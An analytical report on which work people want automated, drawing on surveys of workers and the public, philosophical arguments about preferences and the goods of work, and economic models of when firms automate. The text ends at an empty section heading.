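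People may also keep a task for reasons that have little to do with the work. The survey included questions about whether a task showed others that the worker was busy or valuable, and whether the worker would lose influence by giving it up. Somebody who compiles a weekly report that nobody reads might want to keep it because it puts their name in front of the director every Friday, which is a good reason for them to resist automation but a weak one for anyone else.

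Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind, used a four-country survey, supported by Google DeepMind, to try to measure how much people value such rewards beyond pay. Workers rated how important various aspects of work were to them, and he grouped the workers by the type of reward they rated highest. He then offered them a guaranteed income if they left their job, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps of ten percentage points to 120%, with benefits such as healthcare and pensions unchanged. He also asked how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income.

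| What people valued most in work | Share of those classified | Would refuse 120% of salary to leave | What most would do with a basic income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | 23% | Volunteering or caring (57%) |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | Leisure or travel (79%) |
| Belonging and company at work | 23% | 17% | Volunteering or caring (51%) |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 17% | Other paid work or a business (55%) |

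About three quarters of the workers in these categories valued something other than money most, and the share was similar for office and manual workers. But the method inflates that figure. About 2,000 of the 6,224 people classified gave their top rating to two or three kinds of reward, and Jacobs put them in whichever of those categories fewer people rated that highly. Somebody who said pay and purpose were both very important therefore counted as valuing purpose most. He reports that his main results held without this rule.

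People are attached to their jobs, but only to a limited extent. Although 81% said they were satisfied with their job, slightly more than half would leave it for a guaranteed 80% of their present salary. The guarantee may have attracted some of them, since no ordinary salary is certain.

In India, 29% refused even 120%, compared with 16% to 18% in the other three countries. This raises the overall share, but the Indian sample is unusual because Jacobs recruited it online and 77% of its members had degrees. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 70% of American workers called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, which suggests that work matters to many more people than would refuse to leave it.

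People might also refuse because they expect a promotion, which would make an offer based on today's salary a bad deal, but Jacobs concludes that expected pay rises can't fully explain the refusals. If they did, young people would hold out for the most, because they have the most pay rises ahead of them. Among people who accepted an offer, those aged 18 to 29 asked for the least, an average of 73% of their salary, compared with 78% among those aged 55 and over. Expected pay rises may still explain some refusals, because the extra money that purpose-driven workers demanded was greatest in professional and managerial jobs, where careers tend to progress furthest.

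The offers were also hypothetical, and people may behave differently when the money is real. Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them accepted lower offers. Perhaps the threat made them cautious, or perhaps people who were already unhappy in their jobs were more likely to expect AI to replace them. A single survey isn't enough to determine which.

The survey can mislead anyone who uses it to decide which tasks to automate. Jacobs offered people their time back, and many of them wanted it for their families, for volunteering or for a business of their own. Automating a task seldom gives workers that time. When software takes over the layouts, the art director still works a full week but spends more of it on budgets and meetings. She might gladly leave the job in exchange for 80% of her salary and still object to losing the part she likes best.

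## Do customers and the public draw the line where workers do?

An art director's clients see the layout and the bill but don't know which parts of her job she enjoys, so they might welcome any machine that does good work cheaply. In surveys, Americans take roughly that view of most jobs, but there are some they don't want automated however good the machine is.

### How the Harvard survey worked

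The fullest evidence comes from *Performance or Principle*, a working paper that Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School published in October 2025. They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, and the sample matched the adult population on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each person read the O*NET title and description of ten occupations picked at random. The survey produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation.

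For each occupation, people said whether today's AI should help workers with the core tasks, and whether it should take those tasks over completely. They then answered again, imagining an AI that does those tasks better than people and costs much less.

| | Today's AI | A better and much cheaper AI |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations that most raters would automate | 30.0% | 58.3% |
| Support for AI as an aid to workers | 94% | Nearly 96% |

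The two rows may not measure the same thing. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article republished by SUFE, a Shanghai university, gives the figures for AI as an aid as shares of respondents and the figures for automation as shares of occupations. Either way, hardly anyone objects to workers getting help from AI.

Friis and Riley distinguish two kinds of objection to automation. Performance-based objections concern the machine's accuracy, reliability, speed or cost and fade as the machine improves, while principle-based objections remain. They conclude that resistance in most occupations is about performance, and that only about 12% are off limits on principle.

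Their figures seem more mixed than that. For about 660 occupations, most raters opposed automation with today's AI. With the better AI, a majority supported automating about 270 of these but not the other 390. Only about 110 occupations are in the off-limits group. If a majority supported automating none of those, which seems likely, about 280 occupations remain that people neither clearly thought it wrong to automate nor wanted automated.

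Better technology was not enough to win support for automating some jobs, including nuclear reactor operator, sports medicine physician and baker. Raters may have doubted that any machine could be trusted with a reactor, whatever the researchers told them to imagine. Others may have worried about the workers, or liked the idea of a person baking their bread.

### Which jobs stay off limits

Friis and Riley measured principle-based objections with seven statements about each job. One was that the job should stay "off-limits to machines" however far AI advances, and another was about feeling betrayed after discovering that someone had used AI in the job. They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point.

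They then estimated a 95% range for each occupation's average, to allow for chance variation. They classed automating a job as morally repugnant if the whole range lay above 4, permissible if it lay below 4, and ambivalent if it included 4. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Market Design, lists ten of the scores.

| High scores | Score | Low scores | Score |
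|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

The off-limits group also includes funeral directors and artists. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* says these occupations share caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership. That fits clergy and therapists better than athletes and judges. A broader explanation may be that the person is part of what the customer wants. For example, a machine could outrun any sprinter, but watching it wouldn't show anyone who the fastest person is.

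Skill doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since biostatisticians score close to file clerks. Weizenbaum wanted to keep computers out of two of the high-scoring jobs, therapist and judge, so many people seem to share his view.

The figure of 12% depends partly on the number of raters. Suppose ratings of the same job have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, which is plausible on a seven-point scale. The average of 25 ratings would then have a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so a job would need to score about 4.7 to count as off limits. With 100 raters, about 4.4 would be enough. A larger survey could therefore put more jobs in both the off-limits and permissible groups, even if people's opinions were the same.

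### When "should" follows "could"

For jobs like file clerk and transportation planner, whether the public thinks machines should do the work depends mostly on whether it thinks they could. People who do these jobs can't count on customers to keep preferring a human once the machine is better. In the off-limits jobs, better machines aren't enough to win acceptance. Friis and Riley expect "moral friction" where machines are capable but the public rejects them, as with school psychologists and fraud examiners. They also describe "latent" zones, such as the work of cashiers and conveyor operators, where the public would accept automation but machines can't yet do the work.

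The occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately many White and female workers. Childcare is an exception on pay, since people resist AI there even though the work is poorly paid. Because resistance protects some workers more than others, Friis and Riley warn that it could worsen economic and racial inequality, though it may reduce inequality between men and women.

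Ratings of whole occupations also hide differences between tasks. A parish priest hears confessions and puts out a newsletter, and someone who would be appalled by a machine hearing confessions may not mind one drafting the newsletter. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which of their own tasks they would use generative AI for, and found that they would use it for some parts of their job but not others. One academic would use AI to get the key points for a lecture but not to write all of it, because "That wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer was happy to have AI make infographics but not pictures of products for sale, because business depends on trust. Workers, then, also object on principle, and their reasons can include their duties to customers.

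### Would proof of benefit change people's minds?

Psychologists Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues study moralisation, in which people come to see something as a matter of right and wrong and not just of preference. For *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, they asked Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal tools and romantic companions. Most people did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial.

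An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported this pattern for three of the four uses studied, so even opponents don't treat every use alike. In a discussion on the newsletter Speak Now Regret Later, one of the researchers said these opponents had told them they wouldn't change their minds no matter how much good a use did, or even if it did no harm.

That supports Friis and Riley's claim that some objections don't depend on performance. The two studies' findings about where such objections come from can both be true, although they seem to disagree. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that one general attitude to AI best explained people's answers across all the uses, while Friis and Riley found strong objections to only a few occupations. People who object to AI art may also be more likely than others to object to AI lawyers, while nearly everyone objects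 more to an AI priest than to an AI file clerk. Some people probably object on principle even to automating the jobs that most raters would automate.

People's behaviour is better evidence of conviction than their predictions about themselves. According to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), which reprints a summary of the research, people who scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation of AI used it 42% less in a later test, even when using it would have benefited them. The researchers measured the attitude up to 573 days before the behaviour, so people can't have made up the conviction afterwards to excuse their choice.

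The summary also suggests that someone who offers several weak reasons against AI in turn is probably reacting from feeling rather than reasoning. The evidence for that is weaker. A single attitude could come from one belief, such as distrust of the companies that make AI, that gives a person grounds to oppose many uses. An objection that ignores consequences can also have a reason behind it, such as the belief that forgiveness has to come from a person. Oldemburgo de Mello accepted in a 2026 essay that a principled stance against AI could be reasonable, but she questioned whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people moralise.

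These convictions are also fairly new. The researchers analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI was moralised at least as much as genetically modified food and vaccines. Moralisation rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If one product can have that effect, later events might change attitudes again, even among people who now say nothing would change their minds.

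### Reasons people give

In *Why (not) use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people whether developers should build AI to do five jobs, and whether they themselves would use it.

| Job | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Interviewer who decides eligibility for government support | 58% | 61% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
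| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |

People who rejected a use were more likely to argue from a rule, for example that it would be wrong in itself for a machine to do the job. Some saw empathy as essential to being human and thought AI lacked it. The teacher came last, which fits the high score Friis and Riley's raters gave childcare workers.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, had 589 US adults judge 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable the uses were: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability. Better technology can reduce the risk and increase the benefit, but it does much less to reduce dishonesty and may even increase it, since a chatbot that passes for a friend deceives people more thoroughly as it improves. Most real objections probably mix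 concerns about performance with concerns about principle, so sorting whole occupations by one or the other is a simplification.

### What can a question about a superior machine show?

Friis and Riley's result depends on people imagining a machine that doesn't exist. That is easy when the machine replaces a file clerk, because everyone knows what better filing would be, but much harder when it replaces a therapist. Someone who believes that comfort counts only when it comes from a person can't imagine a machine outperforming a therapist, and so may reject the question's premise. Others may not believe that the machine would work. Both would appear in the results as people unpersuaded by better performance.

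Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, found that people who read that AI would become highly intelligent also expected it to be more moral. A rater who hears that AI outperforms a hearing officer may therefore assume that it is also fairer, although the question mentions only performance and cost. Some of the rise from 30% to 58% could come from this assumption.

The same people also answered both versions, one after the other. Only the quality and cost of the machine changed, so some may have felt that their answer should change too. Asking separate groups would have avoided this problem.

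The researchers didn't ask people about automating their own jobs. Riley acknowledges that "It's easy for respondents to say all this hypothetically" and that they may be less comfortable once it starts to happen. The researchers also described the machine as cheap without saying who would keep the savings or what would happen to the people it replaced. Respondents may answer differently depending on whether they picture lower prices or a neighbour out of work.

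Approving of a machine is also different from wanting to deal with it. In the survey by Mun and colleagues, 63% thought developers should build an AI telemarketer, but only 46% would use one. For an AI teacher, slightly more people would use one than thought developers should build it. Friis and Riley's ranking of occupations is probably more reliable than their percentages, because most of these problems would push people's answers about different jobs in the same direction.

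### What people hand over in their own lives

Wheeler and colleagues asked about 45 everyday scenarios, including booking travel, managing medication, keeping a journal and cancelling unused subscriptions. Each participant considered nine, one from each of nine areas of life.

For travel, 21.1% of answers favoured handing over the entire task and 10.4% favoured handing over none of it. For mental health and emotional support, 10.0% favoured handing over everything and 31.8% nothing. Answers about personal finances were split, with 17.0% for everything and 18.7% for nothing, so an average would describe few people's views well.

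People were willing to hand over more if they trusted the AI, had already used it for the task, or expected to save money. They wanted to hand over less if they feared that life would become less exciting or fulfilling, much as workers are reluctant to give up tasks they enjoy. Worry about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

Participants who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should work. In 48.0% of the 2,156 usable answers, they wanted it to act or produce the result by itself, and in 66.2% they wanted help or collaboration. About a quarter of the answers included both. One person wanted an AI to adjust their health routine "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

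Wheeler and colleagues call this preference "bounded autonomy" and describe it as common, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the person. The true share is probably higher, since nobody asked about it directly and some people may have taken it for granted. The answers don't show how much higher.

They had at least two reasons. The first is that AI makes mistakes. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.02 for an AI agent alone, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a person and an AI together. One participant wanted an agent that cancels subscriptions to show "proof that it did", and a research assistant to link to the exact place in a document where it had found something. People who check for this reason might stop once the AI had been right often enough.

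The second applies where taking part is the point of the activity. In about nine in ten answers on coping with emotional distress, people asked for support or collaboration, and one person wanted "a sounding board". If an AI wrote a whole journal entry, even without a mistake, the person would lose the chance to think through their day, so greater accuracy gives them no reason to step back.

Most participants (61.9%) had a positive view of AI, so Americans in general would probably hand over less to it. Wheeler and colleagues also asked participants who wanted little or no automation why, but have not reported the answers. Those answers would have been the most direct test of how many objections are about mistakes and how many are about the activity itself.

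### Comparing workers with the public

No survey has asked workers and their customers the same question about the same tasks, but some of Wheeler and colleagues' scenarios closely match tasks that Shao and colleagues asked workers about. The table puts both groups' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The public's figures are averages for a whole area of life, so they are only a rough guide to its views on a particular task.

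| Task | People who do it for a living | The public, for that area of life |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling appointments | 5.00 (tax preparers) | 3.37 (communication) |
| Tracing lost baggage | 1.50 (ticket agents) | 3.40 (travel) |
| Writing stories and articles | 1.60 (editors) | 2.93 (creative work) |
| Examining accounts | 1.75 (accountants) | 3.07 (personal finance) |

In the last three rows, the public seems more willing to automate the work than the people who do it. That makes sense for baggage, because travellers mainly want the bag back, while an agent may find returning it satisfying. But the table probably exaggerates the gap. The workers' figures come from the two ends of Stanford's ranking, where chance matters most, while an average across five scenarios will tend to fall near the middle.

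At the level of occupations, workers and the public seem closer. Data entry keyers, who appear in both the Stanford and the Harvard surveys, were about as keen to automate their activity logs (4.25) as their filing, and the public finds it permissible for AI to take over their job. Both groups also resist automation in the arts. The public puts artists off limits, and graphic designers gave a score of 1.71 to having AI prepare their illustrations and rough sketches.

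The agreement between the public and data entry keyers can be misleading, however, because they answered different questions. Friis and Riley asked the public about all the core tasks of the job, in effect the whole job. Shao and colleagues asked the keyers about one task at a time, so a keyer who would happily let AI keep the logs has not agreed to let it do the rest of the job.

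## If people want a task automated, does it follow that it should be?

If a data entry keyer wants AI to keep her activity logs, that is a good reason to let it, but not always a sufficient one, because automating a task can also have bad effects on other people. Survey studies tend not to address this. Shao and colleagues label tasks that are both wanted and possible to automate "green light," which sounds like permission to automate them.

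Workers' wishes are strong evidence of what is good for them, but much weaker evidence of what is good for everyone else a task affects. Their wishes should therefore settle whether to automate the task only when the workers bear nearly all the consequences.

### Why workers' wishes are strong evidence

Workers know things about a task that a job description leaves out, such as what a teacher learns about her pupils by marking their books. They also have to do the work that remains after a task is automated. If a new tool turns an interesting job into checking a machine's output, the worker will spend all week checking, and the manager who bought the tool may never notice the change.

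The philosopher Daniel Hausman has tried to say when people's choices are good evidence of what benefits them. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out his three conditions:

- They have true beliefs about their options.
- They are competent judges of what is good for them.
- They are choosing for their own benefit.

Someone who refuses a drink because she knows it contains arsenic meets all three conditions. If she had never heard of arsenic and accepted the drink, we could learn nothing from her choice about what was good for her. The keyer also seems to meet all three, since she knows the logs, knows they bore her and wants a better working day.

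Hersch objects that the same reasoning supports other evidence, such as surveys of life satisfaction, and gives no way to choose between them when they conflict. Suppose the keyers want their logs automated, but a year later they are less satisfied because only the harder work is left. The later answer probably deserves more weight, because by then they know what they could only guess at before. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also argues that someone still has to show that preferences are reliable enough to use in this way.

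### Workers may misjudge the technology

The airline pilots who complained about false alarms from ground proximity warnings were right about the alarms, which they heard themselves, but no single pilot could see the crashes the warnings prevented.

Workers can also trust a machine too much. A first officer who liked flying the highly automated L-1011 could not easily notice that his manual flying was getting worse.

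Workers may be wrong about automation, but that is no reason to prefer anyone else's opinion. The Stanford experts agreed only moderately about what AI could do, and people who sell the technology have a reason to exaggerate. Pilots have a strong reason to judge equipment carefully because they will be on board if it fails. Where workers may be mistaken, employers can let them try a tool and then ask again. This works well for tools that keep logs but badly for tools that prevent rare disasters, which have to be judged using figures from many workplaces.

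### Workers may want to keep work that others would be better off without

An experienced taxi driver had good reason to oppose ride-hailing apps, which made his knowledge of the streets much less valuable. His opposition accurately reflected his own interests, but it was little evidence of whether passengers and new drivers would gain.

Some work may do more harm than good. Gheaus and Herzog (2016), in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, point out that people can have skill, colleagues and respect in a job that is useless or destructive. They suggest that some who worked in finance before the 2008 crash might see their own jobs that way.

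But having an interest in the outcome doesn't make an objection wrong. The company that sells the app has an interest too, and usually more money to promote it. The driver's fear also shows who will bear the cost. That fear is a better reason to protect his income than to keep passengers dependent on him, since a city could compensate him and still allow the apps.

The Stanford survey asked workers how much they wanted a task automated without asking them to assume their pay was safe. A low score might therefore mean that they like the task or that they need the salary. Asking again with pay guaranteed would help separate these reasons.

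### Wishes adapt to what people are used to

Philosophers call a wish an "adaptive preference" when people form it because unjust conditions have limited their options. Women in a society that bars them from university may say they don't want to go, but that is a poor reason to keep barring them. Cholbi (2018), in *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference*, compares such people to the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides he never liked them.

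Cholbi argues that the desire to work is itself adaptive. Most people have to work to live, often for poor pay and under bosses who control much of what they do. They have hardly any experience of a decent life without a job, so they can't seriously imagine one. As evidence that the desire is distorted, he says people like work in general more than their opinions of its parts justify. In a 2008 survey, 51% of American workers were satisfied with their job, but fewer than half were very satisfied with any of six aspects of it, including hours, income and pension.

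This evidence is weak. "Very satisfied" is a stricter standard than "satisfied", and the six aspects leave out colleagues and whether the work is interesting or useful. Someone can reasonably like her job despite a poor pension. Cholbi also notes that lottery winners and retirees often keep working when they hardly need the money, although they too grew up in a culture that prizes work.

His general point still matters for single tasks, and it applies to wanting automation as well as to resisting it. A teacher in Punjab with 70 pupils and a month's backlog of marking may be desperate for AI to do it, but with 25 pupils she might prefer to do it herself. If the education authority gives her only the software she asks for, her class will still be overcrowded.

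One reply is that everyone's wishes adapt, and usually should. Cholbi says that when a favourite coffee shop closes, it makes sense to stop wanting to go there. Nobody forms wishes under ideal conditions, so an expert could use this objection to dismiss any answer he disliked, most easily those of people who already have little say. Cholbi wants policymakers to give less weight to the desire for work, but he also wants them to help people get used to alternatives through shorter working weeks and earlier retirement. The same approach to automating a task would be to improve people's conditions and then ask them again. The teacher's answer would mean more if she could choose between the software and a smaller class.

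### Other people bear some of the consequences

Suppose a nurse finds recording patients' vital signs dull and would gladly leave it to a sensor. Her patients need someone or something to notice when they get sicker. The sensor might do this better, because it can measure all night, or worse, because a nurse at the bedside can also see that a patient is pale and confused. Whether she finds the task dull doesn't affect which is true.

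The same problem arises when workers enjoy a task that a machine does more safely. The philosopher Danaher (2019) argues in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* that if self-driving cars really are safer, it would be wrong for people to insist on driving, knowing that they put others at greater risk. In that case, a bus driver's love of driving would count for little against the safety of passengers and pedestrians.

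Workers may consider other people as well as themselves. Some of the Punjab teachers who kept AI out of their marking had their pupils in mind. But workers can be wrong about what other people want, so it is better to ask the people affected or measure what happens to them. A hospital could compare how quickly staff notice that a patient is getting worse on wards with and without the sensors.

### One office judged by four standards

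If other people's interests also count, someone has to weigh them against the worker's. Philosophers and economists disagree about how to do this, and a hypothetical case shows why the disagreement matters.

Ten caseworkers in a city office decide who gets emergency grants for rent and food. They would like software to make the decisions, because refusing desperate people upsets them. The software makes slightly fewer mistakes than they do and takes a day instead of three weeks. The office would then need only four of them.

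**Total gain.** In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed what is now called the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so. Economists usually measure a gain by what people would pay for it and a loss by what they would accept to put up with it. In this case, the city saves $390,000 a year in pay and spends $90,000 on the software.

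| Who is affected | Gain or loss per year |
|---|---|
| The city | +$300,000 |
| Applicants, who get faster answers | +$50,000 |
| Six caseworkers who lose their jobs | −$200,000 |
| Total | +$150,000 |

The software passes even if the six caseworkers get nothing. The case for going ahead would be much stronger if the city actually paid them $200,000 a year, because they would be no worse off and the city would still be $100,000 ahead.

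The table also undervalues the applicants. People who can't pay their rent can't offer much for a faster answer, however badly they need it. People may also pay for things that are bad for them. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue that cost-benefit analysis has only a tenuous claim to promote welfare, partly because false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them.

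**Priority to the worst off.** On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Someone about to lose her flat is probably worse off than a caseworker who has to find another job, so getting the grant three weeks sooner matters a great deal. This strengthens the case for the software, especially if the city spends its savings on more grants.

But the conclusion could change if the mistakes affect different people. Software that is more accurate on average might still wrongly refuse more people with unusual circumstances, such as those without a fixed address. These people may be the worst off, and the average error rate wouldn't show the harm to them.

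**The goods of work.** Gheaus and Herzog identify four things besides money that people get from work:

- **Excellence:** developing a skill and doing something well.
- **Social contribution:** doing something useful for other people.
- **Community:** doing things together with others on fairly equal terms.
- **Social recognition:** having other people's respect for what one does.

A job can provide some of these without the others. A gravedigger can see that his work is useful but may have no colleagues and little respect. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) notes that people use the word "meaning" loosely when they talk about work, so it helps to separate these parts.

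Money can't buy these goods, and most people spend too much of their time at work to find them elsewhere. Gheaus and Herzog therefore think it unjust to organise work so that people can't get these goods in their jobs or outside them, if it could be organised differently. In the grants office, the six caseworkers would lose all four goods at least for a while, and the $200,000 wouldn't make up for the loss. The four who stay will lose the chance to use their judgement if they only confirm the software's decisions, but they may contribute more than before if they help applicants find somewhere to live.

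This standard is useful for redesigning the jobs, but it doesn't give a way to weigh an applicant's three weeks against a caseworker's skill. Gheaus and Herzog accept that income may come first when resources are scarce, and the applicants at this office are short of money for food.

Besides a correct decision, an applicant who is refused may want a person who can explain it, listen to what the form left out, change the decision and take the blame if it was wrong. Software can print a reason, but nobody can hold it responsible. This objection is based on principle, and it is one way to make sense of Weizenbaum's view that computers shouldn't act as judges.

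People often answer for decisions they didn't make, so the head of the office could answer for the decisions its software makes. That would be enough only if she could find out why the software refused someone and had the time and authority to reverse the refusal. An official who signs two hundred refusals a day without reading them isn't really answering for them.

Applicants need an explanation much more when the answer is no. The office could let the software approve grants by itself and send every case it would refuse to a caseworker. Most successful applicants would get their money in a day, and everyone else would get a person's judgement. This would probably take more than four caseworkers, so the city would save less. The caseworkers would also keep the part of the job they most wanted to lose. Their distress is a good reason to give them more support and more time for each case,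 but not to leave the refusals to software.

### The case for less work

This report has so far treated losing work as a loss, but many people have thought the opposite. Spencer (2023) notes in *Technology and work* that people have long argued that life would be better if machines did the work. Adam Smith and other early economists saw work as a painful chore and hoped machines would reduce it. Wanting to be rid of toil is reasonable, and few people who own a washing machine would go back to doing the laundry by hand.

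Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He expected "technological unemployment", which happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, to be temporary. The little work left could be shared out in a fifteen-hour week. He was less sure that people would enjoy the free time, because "we have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy".

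Danaher goes further and welcomes the end of paid work. He accepts that many people like their jobs, but argues that work is badly organised as a system. Taking a job makes sense for each person, but when everyone does so, the result is insecure employment, unequal pay, bosses with arbitrary power and work that takes over people's free time. He also argues that people could live better without having to earn a living, provided they had an income. Here he assumes, for the sake of argument, that automation can end work.

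Danaher also sees a problem with his own position. Machines good enough to end paid work might also take over science and the relief of suffering, which people might have hoped to do with their free time. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), he proposed that people integrate technology into their own lives and abilities. He later decided that this was uncertain and might pull people back into work. He now suggests a life of friends, family and games. He counts as a game any activity that people pursue for its own sake, under rules that make it harder than it needs to be. For example, making a sword by hand can still be worth doing well, even though nobody needs a blacksmith to do it any more.

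Danaher replies to Gheaus and Herzog in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He agrees that money can't replace the four goods of work, but says people can find them in unpaid activities such as sport, hobbies and his own blog. He argues that jobs seem the natural place to find them only because jobs take up so much time. Gheaus and Herzog largely accept this, since they say a basic income or much shorter hours would weaken their case. Jacobs's finding that most workers, though not all, would give up their job for a guaranteed income also fits Danaher's view.

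Contribution is the hardest of the four to replace. *Good Work* criticises Gheaus and Herzog for giving it too little importance, and argues that people will mostly want work only if they want part of their life to be about the good of others. A game, as Danaher defines it, serves no larger purpose. People could still look after relatives and friends, but this would probably not satisfy everyone who now teaches or nurses strangers.

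Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, is more concerned about the transition, when some people have lost their work and most still have theirs. He argues that people build up meaning over their lives, so a new activity may not make up for the loss of an old one, even if it is just as good. A translator who loses her profession at 55 can join a choir, but singing doesn't draw on the thirty years she spent learning to translate.

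### Less work or worse work

The economist David Spencer agrees that people should work less but doubts that technology will bring it about. *Fear and hope in an age of mass automation* (Spencer, 2018) cites figures showing that output per hour rose about fifteenfold in the United States and eighteenfold in Europe between 1870 and 1998, while hours per worker fell by little more than half. The fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted for 2030, now four years away, is not close. Spencer thinks Keynes overlooked how far advertising would keep people wanting more, and how little power workers would have to turn higher productivity into time off.

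He expects technology to do more damage to the quality of work than to its quantity. Employers can use it to monitor staff from moment to moment, keep them on call outside working hours, and hire people for single jobs without sick pay or holidays. Cheap labour can also make machines not worth buying, which is why people in Britain still wash cars by hand.

His forecast that work will persist depends on the history of earlier machines, and AI could turn out differently. But the point about quality holds for anyone who still has a job. If the grants office adopts the software, the remaining caseworkers could get a four-day week and more time with each applicant, or a screen that counts the refusals they process each hour. Either outcome would be consistent with their wish to have software make the decisions.

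In *Envisioning the Future of Work*, Spencer (2026) criticises both of the usual responses to automation, from economists who want to keep people in work because it is good for them and from "post-work" writers who want to abolish it because it is meaningless. He thinks each side mistakes its view of today's jobs for a truth about work itself, which in his view can be miserable or fulfilling depending on how it is organised and who controls it. He wants technology to remove drudgery, shorten hours and improve the work that remains. He thinks this would require workers to share in owning and running their workplaces, because owners now decide what the machines are for.

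## Why do firms automate work that people would rather keep, and neglect work they would hand over?

Spencer objects that owners decide what machines are for. Many economists would reply that owners can't ignore other people for long, because workers who dislike a job ask for more money or leave, and customers who dislike a service go elsewhere. That reply holds only if wages and prices reflect what people lose, which they often don't.

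### An hour at the hotel desk

Suppose a hotel installs a machine to check guests in. Each hour of work the machine does saves the hotel $10, because the receptionist now folds towels that somebody else used to fold. She liked meeting the guests and would have given up $6 an hour in pay to keep doing it. The guests together would have paid $7 an hour to deal with a person. The machine therefore saves $10 an hour but costs the receptionist and guests $13, a net loss of $3, so it fails the Kaldor-Hicks test.

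Whether it pays the hotel depends on how much of the $13 reaches the hotel's accounts.

| Losses that reach the hotel | Hotel's gain per hour |
|---|---|
| Neither | +$10 |
| Only the receptionist's $6 | +$4 |
| Only the guests' $7 | +$3 |
| Both | −$3 |

Even if the hotel bears one of the two losses in full, it still profits from using the machine. It will keep the receptionist at the desk only if it bears more than $10 of the $13 in losses.

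Her $6 loss becomes a cost to the hotel if she, or the people who might replace her, won't do the duller job without a raise. That may not happen if there is no other hotel nearby, if a chain sets the same pay everywhere, or if applicants learn what the job is like only after they start. The guests' $7 loss becomes a cost to the hotel if they book elsewhere or would pay more for a staffed desk. But most people choose a hotel by its price and location and discover the machine when they arrive. Once every hotel in town has one, guests can't switch to a hotel with a staffed desk.

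Some customers pay for human contact, which is one reason expensive hotels keep staff in the lobby. But public schools don't charge a price, so parents who want a teacher to do the marking can petition but can't easily take their money elsewhere.

### Losing the sense of being needed

The receptionist lost something because the hotel used the machine. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) describes a loss that occurs even if nobody uses a machine. In its model, workers care about producing something useful and about the difference their own work makes. Once a machine can do the task, the result is as useful as before, but the worker's contribution makes less difference.

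In a hypothetical example, a proofreader would want $30 an hour for work that a machine could do just as well, but she accepts $24 because she knows the books would be full of mistakes without her. Being needed is worth $6 an hour to her. Then a developer builds a proofreading machine that costs $25 an hour to run. The publisher wouldn't buy it if she still accepted $24. But she now knows the books would be fine without her, so she loses $4 of that $6 and won't stay for less than $28, which is more than the machine costs.

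The developer can now charge just under $28 an hour and make a profit of nearly $3. The publisher pays nearly $4 an hour more than it used to for the same proofreading. The proofreader moves to her next-best job, which is about as good for her as this one was at $24. The three together are $1 an hour worse off, because a machine that costs $25 has replaced a person who would have done the work for $24. The developer makes money only because the invention made the human alternative more expensive. In Gans's terms, the developer's return includes the meaning that the invention removes.

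If the machine cost $29 an hour to run, the publisher would keep the proofreader at $28 an hour. Nobody would use the machine, but the publisher would still pay $4 an hour more than before. The developer has no reason to consider that extra cost.

Wages may not rise by the full amount of the loss. Suppose an old contract pays her $26, which is $2 more than she needed to stay. She then bears the first $2 of the loss, and the publisher has to raise her pay by only the other $2.

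Under the model, developers might also have a reason to automate work that people value. Meaningful work often pays less, since people accept lower wages for it, so replacing them with a machine saves less money. But the developer can also profit from the lost meaning, which may make meaningful work the better target. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans added that a developer might gain from showing off a machine before selling it, because the demonstration alone lowers the value of having a person do the work, without improving the output as a better machine would.

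This is a theory, and its importance depends on how much people care about being needed. Chess players know that a phone can beat them and still enjoy the game, so the loss may be small when people do something for its own sake. It is probably larger when someone took up a job because others depended on it. The software engineers who became less satisfied with their work because of AI are only indirect evidence, since AI was actually doing part of it.

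### Why firms automate more than is good for them

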